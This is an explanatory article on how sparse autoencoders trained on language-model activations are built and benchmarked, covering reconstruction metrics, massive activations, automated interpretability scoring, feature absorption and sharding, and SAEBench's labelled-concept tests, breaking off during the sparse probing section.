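# Benchmarks for Sparse Autoencoders and the Models That Pretrained Ones Cover

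## Sparse autoencoders and why they are hard to grade

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It converts each snapshot of that activity into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the snapshot from the few nonzero ones. Researchers hope that each number in the list stands for something a person can name, such as Arabic script, a legal citation or a word beginning with S. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its answers. Since 2023 researchers have published many SAE designs and hundreds of trained SAEs. It is hard to tell which are good, because nobody knows what a correct SAE would contain.

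### Activations, layers and sites

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which it updates step by step. Researchers call any vector they read off partway through this computation an activation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately.

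*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the connection between these parts as a residual stream. Each part reads from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and every output so far. A site is a place where researchers read activations, usually the residual stream, the attention output or the MLP output at a given layer.

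### Superposition

Reading an activation one number, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which starts from the idea that a model represents each feature, meaning a concept or property of the input, as a direction in activation space. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles. If most features are usually absent, a model can use these extra directions and tolerate a little interference when two features occur together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed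 this in a tiny network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The theory is still being developed. *Toy Models* gave its features different importance, whereas *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives them equal importance and separates three regimes. In the first, the network represents no more features than it has dimensions, so their directions can all be at right angles. In the second, it represents more features than it has dimensions, so directions must overlap, but some features are still missing. In the third, directions overlap and all the features are represented.

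If the hypothesis holds for real language models, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to recover that set from examples. Mathematicians call this problem sparse dictionary learning. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken's group at Anthropic both applied SAEs to it in 2023. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, note that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if superposition were false. This matters because later work on single neurons has challenged superposition.

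### Encoder, decoder and loss

The standard SAE has two steps and one training objective:

```
h    = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
x̂    = W_D h + b_D
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁
```

Here x is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by a matrix W_E, adds a bias b_E, and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of the result h is the activation value of one latent. The decoder multiplies h by a matrix W_D and adds a bias b_D to get the reconstruction x̂. Each latent has its own column of W_D, called its decoder direction. The number of latents is the SAE's width, and it normally far exceeds the length of x. Bricken and colleagues used up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, which is the coefficient λ times the L1 norm of h (the sum of its absolute values).

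For example, suppose a sparse autoencoder has three latents for a two-dimensional activation, with unit-length decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. For x = (−3, 4), the encoder computes −3, 5 and −1.4, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving h = (0, 5, 0). The decoder then returns 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4), so one active latent reconstructs x exactly.

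The code h = (1.2, 6, 1) also decodes to (−3, 4), so it rebuilds x just as well. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the first code and 0.82 for this one, and only that difference favors the sparser code.

Now suppose two features are active together, so the input is 5d₁ + 5d₂ = (2, 4). The encoder computes 2, 2 and −4.4, so h = (2, 2, 0), and the decoder returns (0.8, 1.6). The right latents fire, but at 2 instead of 5, because the directions overlap. The method therefore depends on few features being active at a time.

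The L1 penalty also pulls latent activations below their true values. In the first case, lowering the 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the squared error but cuts the penalty by 0.005, so the total loss falls. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this shrinkage with a true value of 1 and λ = 1, where a reconstruction of 1/2 minimises the loss. Researchers also have to fix the length of the decoder directions, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking h and enlarging W_D to match, without making h any sparser. They would rather penalise L0, the number of active latents, but that count changes in jumps, so ordinary training has no gradient to follow.

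### Seven designs

Most later designs try to get closer to L0 or to avoid shrinkage. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen. The main side-by-side comparison covers seven designs, five from that list plus P-annealing and Matryoshka.

- ReLU is the standard design above, with an L1 penalty on every latent.
- Gated SAEs split the encoder into two paths. One determines which latents are on and the other estimates how strongly, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the first.
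- P-annealing changes the penalty during training. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, penalise the sum of the activation values raised to a power p, which starts at 1 (the L1 norm) and falls to 0.2, where the sum behaves more like a count.
- TopK drops the penalty. For each token it keeps the K largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero.
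- BatchTopK makes the same cut over a whole batch of tokens, so that one token can use more than K latents and another fewer.
- JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Values under it become zero, values over it pass through unchanged, and the loss penalises L0 itself through an approximate gradient.
- Matryoshka SAEs divide the latents into nested prefixes (say the first 1,000, the first 4,000, then all of them), and each prefix must reconstruct the input without help from the rest. General concepts therefore tend to end up in the early latents.

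### What a pretrained SAE belongs to

A pretrained SAE is one whose weights somebody has already trained and published. Using one saves considerable training. Shu and colleagues report that in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, an SAE with about 16,000 latents took 4 billion tokens of training text and one with a million latents took 16 billion.

Such an SAE is specific to one model, one layer and one site. One reason is that W_E can only multiply vectors of the right length. The deeper reason is that a direction has meaning only relative to the weights around it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out that one could rotate a model's residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. An SAE trained on the original model would be useless on the rotated copy. Layers also differ, so researchers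 normally train a separate SAE for each, though some have trained one SAE for a group of neighbouring layers with similar activations.

A base model has had only its initial training on next-token prediction, and an instruct model is the same model after further training to follow instructions. Their activations have the same length, so an SAE trained on the base model will run on the instruct model without an error message, but the user has to check whether its latents still mean the same thing.

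Many releases also include transcoders. A transcoder is built much like an SAE, but it predicts a layer component's output from that component's input, while an SAE reproduces its own input.

### No list of true features

Cunningham and colleagues suppose that "ground truth" directions exist and that a good dictionary contains a close match for each. Nobody has a list of these directions for a language model, so researchers can't grade a dictionary by matching its latents to the true features and counting the misses. Every score is instead a proxy, which measures something researchers expect to correlate with having found the right features.

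Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their work and wrote that they "have yet to find anything satisfactory". One candidate was the total information needed to describe the data through the SAE. It failed because runs with hundreds of active latents per token could score better than sparser ones. The group relied instead on reading latents by hand, tracking how often each one fired, checking the reconstruction error, and experimenting on toy models whose features they had chosen themselves. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) still describe the lack of a satisfactory metric as a key obstacle to improving SAEs.

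More data alone would not close this gap, because the definition of a feature is unsettled. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat plus car. The second, "any property that humans understand", excludes properties that a model has discovered but people have not. The third is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. The paper prefers this definition but acknowledges that it is slightly circular. Models trained on chess and Othello games partly avoid the problem, because researchers can list facts about the board, such as a knight on f3, and look for them among the latents. But the researchers choose these facts, and a model may well organise the board differently.

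A low training loss doesn't guarantee that an SAE is informative, even though the loss measures reconstruction and sparsity, the two properties an SAE is supposed to have. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a limiting case, an SAE of unlimited width with an L0 of 1. It has one latent for every distinct direction in which an activation ever points. For each token, only the latent whose decoder direction matches the activation fires, so the reconstruction is perfect. But this SAE is just a lookup table. It doesn't break activations into parts, and a person reading it would learn no more than from the raw activations. Nobody trains such an SAE, but real ones keep getting wider.

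### Splitting and absorption

Two patterns in real SAEs show the same problem at ordinary sizes. In feature splitting, a concept that has one latent in a narrow SAE is divided among several in a wider one. For example, a "math" latent might be replaced by separate latents for "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple instance in a Gemma Scope SAE, where one latent fired on tokens beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens beginning with a capital "L". They do not count this as a fault, and there seems little reason to, since both latents are easy to name and the better level of detail depends on the use.

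Feature absorption is a worse problem, in which a specific latent takes over part of a more general latent's role. Chanin and colleagues examined an SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, a base model with about two billion parameters. Its latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, at best 1) of 0.81. Yet it does not fire on the token "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Latent 1085's decoder direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so the total contribution is similar. Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply damaged the model's ability to give the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent before repeating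 the test.

This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of "starts with S". Suppose the two features have directions of length 1 at right angles. Two separate latents, each firing at 1, have a total L1 norm of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same activation by firing at √2, about 1.41. This lowers the loss, but the "starts with S" latent no longer fires on "short". In a toy version with four known features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently. When one feature fired only in the presence of another, absorption appeared only between those two.

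Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the width or sparsity never removed it. Their evidence from real models is narrow, since it comes from first-letter spelling, but the mechanism applies wherever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Absorption leaves arbitrary gaps in what a latent detects, which is a serious defect for anyone hoping to use one as an alarm for something like deceptive behaviour. People who look only at the texts where a latent fires most strongly will not see these gaps, and the gaps do not show up in the training loss either, because absorption lowers it.

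Researchers have responded by measuring several things at once. SAEBench, the standard suite, has eight evaluations that range from reconstruction to a score for absorption. Karvonen and colleagues first released it in December 2024 and described it in their 2025 paper. They applied it to more than 200 SAEs of their own across the seven designs, and they advise against combining the results into one number because any weighting would be arbitrary.

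## Scores that need no labelled data

Two of the quickest checks on an SAE need only the language model, the SAE and ordinary text. One measures how well the SAE rebuilds activations and how many latents it uses. The other tests how well a language model's description of a latent, written from texts where the latent fires, predicts its activity on other text. Karvonen and colleagues timed each check at about nine minutes for an SAE with 16,000 latents on a single graphics card. Because neither check needs labels, researchers can apply both to any latent, including latents for concepts nobody thought to look for.

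### Sparsity and reconstruction error

L0 is the number of active latents, averaged over tokens. A latent that barely fires adds as much to L0 as one that fires strongly, so *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) also reports an "effective" sparsity, the number of a token's strongest latents needed to reach 75% or 95% of its total activation.

The basic measure of reconstruction is the mean squared error, the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, which differs between models and layers. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a trivial baseline that always outputs the mean activation x̄. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

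```
FVU                = mean of ‖x − x̂‖² / mean of ‖x − x̄‖²
explained variance = 1 − FVU
```

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the mean, and an FVU above 1 means it does worse. Zhang and Wang compared squared error, explained variance and the cosine similarity between x and x̂ across 610 SAEs. The three metrics ranked the SAEs almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97 in absolute value, so reporting all three provides little more evidence than reporting one.

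A dead latent is one that never or almost never fires, so it adds to an SAE's width without adding to what the SAE can represent. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. They cite an earlier SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and in their own experiments up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. They reduced the figure to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Zhang and Wang typically count a latent as dead if its firing frequency is below 1 in 10,000. A latent that fires once in 50,000 tokens is alive by the first rule and dead by the second, so dead-latent rates from different groups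 are comparable only if the cutoffs match.

### Loss recovered and the KL score

Two reconstructions with the same squared error can affect the model very differently, because some directions in an activation matter more to later layers than others. To measure the effect, researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and record its cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. They then place that loss on a scale between two reference points:

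```
loss recovered = (H* − H0) / (H_orig − H0)
```

H_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, H* is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H0 is the loss when zeros replace it (zero-ablation). A perfect SAE scores 1, and an SAE that does no better than zero-ablation scores 0.

If H_orig is 2.5, H* is 2.9 and H0 is 12, the score is (2.9 − 12) / (2.5 − 12) = 9.1 / 9.5, or about 0.96. The score is close to 1 even though a rise of 0.4 in the loss means that the model typically gives the correct token only about two-thirds of the probability it gave before. This happens because H0 is so high. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed so far, and the resulting loss of 12 is worse than the 10.8 from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. Even an SAE that raised the loss to 3.45, cutting the typical probability of the correct token by more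 than half, would score 0.90.

The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained recovered 98.2% of the loss by this formula. Yet with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They prefer to report this compute equivalent, which is easier to interpret but requires knowing how loss falls with training compute for the model family. Outsiders often don't know this. The plain difference H* − H_orig avoids the baseline problem and needs no extra information.

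The baseline also makes scores from different sites hard to compare. Zeroing the output of a single MLP usually raises the loss far less than zeroing the residual stream. If H0 were 3.0 instead of 12, an SAE that caused the same rise from 2.5 to 2.9 would score 0.2.

Cross-entropy has another blind spot, since it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the model gives that token 50%, a second token 40% and a third 10%. If the SAE swaps the last two figures, the loss stays the same although the model's predictions have changed. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D compares the two whole distributions, and researchers normalise it in a similar way:

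```
KL score = 1 − D(P_SAE ‖ P_orig) / D(P_ablated ‖ P_orig)
```

*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used both scores to test a training penalty meant to reduce feature splitting and absorption. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, most of the SAEs reached full loss recovery, but the KL score of the BatchTopK SAEs averaged 0.962. The KL score reflected a shift in the model's predictions that loss recovered did not. Like loss recovered, it uses the zero-ablation baseline, so its values are also higher than the damage to the model would suggest.

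### Why one value of L0 is not enough

Explained variance means little without L0, because any SAE can reconstruct better by using more latents. Principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses activations along their directions of greatest variance, reconstructs them perfectly if it keeps every direction. Karvonen and colleagues include PCA as a baseline, with an L0 about equal to the length of the activation vector.

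Measurements of Gemma Scope SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) show why explained variance should be compared at similar L0. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an SAE with about 65,000 latents explained more variance than one with about 16,000, by 78.7% to 75.5% at an L0 near 40 and by 82.3% to 79.4% at an L0 near 80. Comparing the narrow SAE at an L0 of 82 with the wide one at an L0 of 38 would make the narrow SAE look slightly better, by 79.4% to 78.7%.

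Comparing SAEs at a single matched L0 is still not enough, because the gap between two designs can shrink or reverse as L0 changes. Karvonen and colleagues found clear differences in reconstruction between designs at low L0 and much smaller ones at higher L0. Designs that rely on a sparsity penalty also can't hit a chosen L0 exactly. The group recommends training several SAEs of each design with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside baselines trained in the same way, and comparing their curves. The curves show whether a change improves the score at a given L0 or only makes the SAE denser.

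Comparing SAEs of different widths needs similar care because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a wider SAE has a looser bottleneck. Picking one latent out of a million conveys about 20 bits of information, compared with about 10 for one out of a thousand. A wide SAE can therefore reach a lower error at the same L0 even if its latents are no better.

### Special tokens and massive activations

Many transformers have a few enormous values, called massive activations, at a few token positions, often at the beginning-of-sequence token placed before the text. Early MLP layers produce them, and later attention heads direct much of their attention to those positions, a pattern known as an attention sink. Squared error grows with the square of an activation's size, so a handful of these tokens can dominate the explained variance of a whole dataset.

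Delisle and Tan measured the effect using the first principal component (PC1), the single direction along which the activations vary most. In the middle layers of ten models, PC1 carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs reconstructed this one direction almost perfectly, which left nearly all the error in the other directions. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

```
FVU outside PC1 ≈ FVU / (1 − w₁)
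```

This approximation held to within 0.2% in the models they tested. For GPT-2, w₁ is about 0.97, and an SAE left 0.43% of the total variance unexplained but about 14% of the variance outside PC1. Their SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

Leaving out the tokens that cause the problem sometimes solves it. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1's share of the variance without the first position in each sequence, and then also without special tokens, which mark the beginning, end or padding of a text.

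| Model | All tokens | First position dropped | Special tokens dropped too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In the Pythia and Qwen models, massive activations also occur at ordinary positions, so the usual exclusions barely help. The result can even depend on whether the tokenizer adds a beginning-of-sequence token. When Delisle and Tan ran Llama-3.1-8B without that token, dropping the first position lowered PC1's share only from 98% to 91%.

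SAEBench excludes special tokens from all its evaluations because the developers of some published SAEs never trained on them. Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Judging by the figures above, which come from nearby layers, excluding these tokens should remove most of the distortion in Gemma-2-2B but very little in Pythia-160M.

Delisle and Tan then tested published SAEs on text from Wikipedia. They covered Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 (for the Gemma 3 models), Llama Scope (for Llama-3.1-8B) and Qwen-Scope (for Qwen models). The examples below come from middle layers.

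| Suite | Model and layer | Latents | L0 | Total variance unexplained | Unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16k | 42 | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-9B, layer 21 | 16k | 35 | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 16k | 61 | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 32k | 32 | 37.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 18 | 64k | 50 | 22.5% | 2,077% |
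| Qwen-Scope, largest activations removed | Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 18 | 64k | 50 | 32.9% | 33.7% |

The SAE for Gemma-2-9B looks much better than the one for Llama-3.1-8B at a similar L0 when scored on total variance, but the two are about equal on variance outside PC1. Across all the layers tested, the median correction (the ratio between the last two columns) was at most 1.05 for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and 98.8 for Qwen-Scope with all tokens included.

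The Qwen-Scope figure mostly reflects a mismatch between training and testing. Qwen-Scope's developers removed activations of extreme length before training but did not publish the cutoff. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, and each removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers. Removing them lowered one SAE's unexplained variance at layer 7 from 102% to 24%. At layer 18 it raised the figure from 22.5% to 32.9%, because the SAE had captured enough of the huge activations to improve its overall score.

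The length of the test passages affects the variance explained, because the first position makes up a larger share of a shorter passage. One published SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance on 128-token passages and 88.1% on 2,049-token passages. Outside the first principal component (PC1), it explained 80.6% and 82.2% of the variance, respectively.

Tokens excluded from a score still matter when the SAE is used. When Delisle and Tan trained an SAE for GPT-2 without the largest activations and then inserted it at every token, the model's loss was 5.32, against 4.11 with a normally trained SAE. Anyone who uses such an SAE to alter a model has to leave the excluded tokens unchanged. Delisle and Tan instead remove PC1 from each activation before it reaches the SAE and add it back afterwards. This cut the error outside PC1 by 34% on Qwen-2.5-7B and by between 0.8% and 4.9% on the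 other models. One likely reason for the larger gain on Qwen is that, whenever a massive activation appeared, the standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1.

### How automated interpretability works

Researchers can check by hand whether latents are understandable to people, but that is slow, so in 2023 OpenAI researchers automated the work for single neurons. According to Zhang and Wang, GPT-4 described each neuron and then predicted the neuron's activation on every token of new text, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. This method, called simulation, is expensive. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, put the cost of earlier methods at about $200,000. Zhang and Wang report that EleutherAI's own cheaper method handles 1.5 million latents for about $1,300.

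The version in SAEBench follows EleutherAI's approach closely:

1. Sample 1,000 latents that are not dead.
2. Run the SAE over 2 million tokens of text, in sequences of 128 tokens, and record where each latent fires.
3. For each latent, collect the sequences with the highest activations, plus others drawn at random with a probability proportional to their activation. Mark the tokens on which the latent fires.
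4. Have a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write a description of the latent from these examples.
5. Assemble 14 test sequences without any marks: 10 random ones, 2 with the highest activations and 2 from the weighted draw. Shuffle them.
6. Give a judge model the description and the 14 sequences, and have it pick out those on which the latent should fire. The latent's score is the share of correct predictions, and the SAE's score is the average over its latents.

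The weighted examples are included because the strongest examples are often unrepresentative. EleutherAI's researchers found that descriptions were too narrow when written from the top examples alone and too broad when written from a uniform sample.

For a latent that fires rarely, the useful range of the score is only about 0.71 to 1. All 10 random sequences will usually be negatives, so a judge that always answers "none" is right on 10 of 14 and scores 0.71. An empty description and a perfect one therefore differ by only four sequences, and each mistake lowers the score by 0.07.

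Automated interpretability scores also tend to fall as reconstruction improves. Zhang and Wang compared them with loss recovered across 246 SAEs from SAEBench and found a rank correlation of −0.66, which reached −0.88 among the narrowest SAEs. L0 probably explains part of this, since a denser SAE reconstructs better but often has latents that are harder to describe. Researchers therefore need to compare interpretability scores across a range of L0 too.

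### Detection and fuzzing

The SAEBench test is a form of detection, in which the judge predicts whether a latent fires anywhere in a sequence. EleutherAI also developed fuzzing, in which the judge sees sequences with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. Zhang and Wang describe a version with 70 sequences per latent, all of which make the latent fire. The marks are correct in 50 and wrong in 20.

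The two tests catch different errors. For example, a latent might fire on the full stop at the end of a legal citation but be described as "legal text". This description scores well in detection, because sequences with a citation are legal text and most random sequences are not. It scores badly in fuzzing, where the judge has to tell a marked full stop from a marked word in the same passage. But fuzzing uses only text on which the latent fires, so it can't show that the latent is inactive on many legal passages. Zhang and Wang report that the combined detection and fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores at 0.61 and take about one-seventeenth of the running time to compute.

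Neither test handles near misses well. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" gets a high score from OpenAI's simulation method because it covers every case where the latent fires. Only texts with "stop" in other phrases would show that the description is too broad, and a small random sample rarely contains any. The test therefore rewards recall (covering the latent's firings) but hardly checks precision (avoiding false alarms). The problem is worse in wider SAEs, whose latents are rarer and more specific.

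Gao and colleagues tried a way of measuring both that takes less compute. An algorithm finds the shortest run of words that still triggers a latent, replaces words that don't matter with wildcards, and tests the resulting pattern on fresh text. For one latent, the pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so 3% of its matches were wrong and it missed 44% of the firings. The method needs no judge, but it cannot capture a latent that responds to a topic or a tone.

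### Do machine judges agree with people?

Jin and colleagues compared human and machine scores directly in 2026. Three people followed the machine's procedure for 30 latents from SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each latent, they read the marked examples, wrote a description and predicted which of 15 new sequences would make it fire, making 450 predictions each. On average, their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini in 97.3% of cases, and the correlation between the human and machine scores was 0.74.

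The match rate overstates the agreement, because most predictions in such a test are easy negatives on which any two careful judges will agree. The correlation is more informative, since it measures whether the latents that are hard for people to describe are also hard for the machine. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people, and with only 30 latents, a correlation of 0.74 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.87. This is decent support for using an SAE's average score, but weaker support for relying on the score of a single latent. The annotators also had only high-school-level English, so the study provides little evidence about latents that respond to subtle features of the language.

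In the same study, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge made little difference. For each of five designs, the new scores correlated with the originals at between 0.81 and 0.94, and the ranking of the designs stayed the same. But both models come from OpenAI. Delisle and Tan had a Qwen model and a Mistral model swap the roles of writer and judge. For the 100 most important latents of an SAE on Pythia-1.4B, the score was 0.55 in one arrangement and 0.67 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Absolute scores are therefore hard to compare between studies that use different models.

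*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that when a score relies on a written description, a low score can mean that the latent is obscure, that the description is poor or that the judge misapplied it. The score alone doesn't show which, so the paper adapts existing methods to work without a description.

### Mixed and duplicated latents

A latent can also score well when it should not. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, but the strongest examples are all about Socrates. The description will probably mention only Socrates. If two of the four positive test sequences are about Los Angeles, the judge misses those two and gets the other 12 right, for a score of 0.86. If all four happen to be about Socrates, the score is 1.

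Zhang and Wang, who gave this example, propose that an SAE's latents should form an "atomic interpretable unit basis", a set of units that people can use as coordinates when they explain a model's behaviour. This purpose leads to five requirements. Each latent should stand for one concept, each concept should have only one latent, the latents should cover all the concepts, none should be unused, and only a few should be active on any input. The first four amount to a one-to-one match between latents and concepts, and the fifth reflects how much a person can take in. Reconstruction scores are a rough test of coverage, dead-latent counts test for unused latents, and L0 measures how many latents are active. Automated interpretability helps assess only whether each latent has a single meaning, so two copies of the same latent would both pass.

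A one-to-one match requires a fixed list of concepts, but feature splitting suggests there may not be one. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their tests depend on the chosen level of detail.

Their main criticism of existing scores is that they give every latent equal weight, although a few latents do much of the work. They define a latent's dominance on a token as its share of the total activation:

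```
dominance of latent i = |hᵢ| / (|h₁| + |h₂| + … + |hₘ|)
```

An SAE's dictionary contains thousands of latents, but in the median SAE the 10 that fire most often supply 7.8% of the activation on a typical input. In some SAEs they supply more than 30%. A misleading description of one of these latents distorts a large part of what a person reads about each token.

Their alternative test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), sorts the latents into four groups by average dominance and samples 20 from each. For each sampled latent, a small Mistral model writes a description of at most 15 words from the 20 sequences on which the latent fires most strongly. The model then answers 20 questions, each with three other sequences, one on which the latent fires strongly, one moderately, and one weakly or not at all. Using only the description, it ranks the three by how strongly the latent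 fires. The score is the share of questions with the order exactly right, and guessing would give 17%.

Every question includes a strong example, so a latent can't pass just because it rarely fires. The ranking also catches errors that are missed by testing only whether a latent fires. Zhang and Wang took 80 artificial latents and wrote false descriptions that swapped the causes of strong and moderate firing. DAME scored the true description higher in all 80 cases, while detection and fuzzing did so in at most 22.

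Zhang and Wang applied DAME to more than 600 SAEs and about 28,000 latents. The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8% and the rest 64.1%, and the dominant latents did worse in 65% of the SAEs. The gap remained when they allowed longer descriptions, compared latents with similar firing rates, or used other models as writer and judge. It is statistically solid but small, and it did not appear in every design. A low DAME score does not prove that a latent has several meanings, because a latent with one clear meaning will lose points if its short description leaves out what makes it fire more strongly. The test still depends on a language model's judgement, as Zhang and Wang concede.

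Zhang and Wang measure duplication without a judge, counting two latents as redundant when their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical). To check that this measure tracks meaning, they compared written descriptions for 95,206 pairs of latents. Pairs with more similar directions tended to have more similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of latents had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average latent.

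Many of these partners fire on different inputs, so a reader of their descriptions would not notice the overlap. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, latent 41902 fires on "the" and latent 46571 on possessives such as "whose". In the text examined, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Their decoder directions still have a similarity of 0.74. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in a set of test prompts, and both directions raised the score of "aim" as the next word by similar amounts. They call this pattern feature sharding.

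Sharding differs from feature absorption, although an SAE can have both. Among pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired at mostly separate positions, as in sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired, as can happen with absorption. Each latent in a sharded pair can have an accurate description and a high interpretability score, but someone tracing the model's behaviour would still attribute the same effect to "the" in one sentence and to possessives in the next.

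## Tests that use labelled concepts and interventions

SAEBench's other six evaluations examine whether an SAE has a latent for a particular concept, or whether changing that latent changes what the model does. Reconstruction and automated interpretability scores can't show either. Each of the six uses texts or words that people have labelled, for example by profession, language or first letter. Sparse probing and the absorption score only read the latents, while the other four change some latents and measure the effect. Karvonen and colleagues timed all six on an SAE with 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B.

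| Test | Labelled data | Change to the latents | Setup (minutes) | Each SAE (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Texts sorted by profession, product, sentiment, language or topic | None | 15 | 3 |
| Absorption | First letters of tokens | None | 33 | 26 |
| RAVEL | Facts about cities and Nobel laureates | Copied from another name | 45 | 45 |
| Unlearning | Multiple-choice questions | Set to negative values | 33 | 10 |
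| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Biographies and reviews with two labels each | Set to zero | 22 | 6 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Biographies and reviews in several classes | Set to zero | 5 | 2 |

Labels make the results concrete but limit how much of an SAE the tests can cover. A test with 35 concepts and one latent per concept covers at most 35 of an SAE's 16,000 or more latents.

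Four of the tests rely on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a concept. A probe multiplies each input number by a learned weight, adds the results and classifies the text as positive if the total passes a threshold. Logistic regression is a standard way to fit the weights.

### Sparse probing

If an SAE has a latent for French text, a person should be able to recognise French by watching that latent alone. Sparse probing measures how well this works. For each concept, the procedure in SAEBench is:

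1. Take 4,000 labelled texts for training and 1,000 for testing, and cut each to 128 tokens.
2. Run the SAE on every token and average each latent's activation over the text.
3. Rank the latents by how much their average differs between positive and negative texts, and keep the top k.
4. Fit a logistic regression that sees only those k latents.
5. Record its accuracy on the test texts.

```
relevance of latent i = | mean of hᵢ on positive texts − mean of hᵢ on negative texts |
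```

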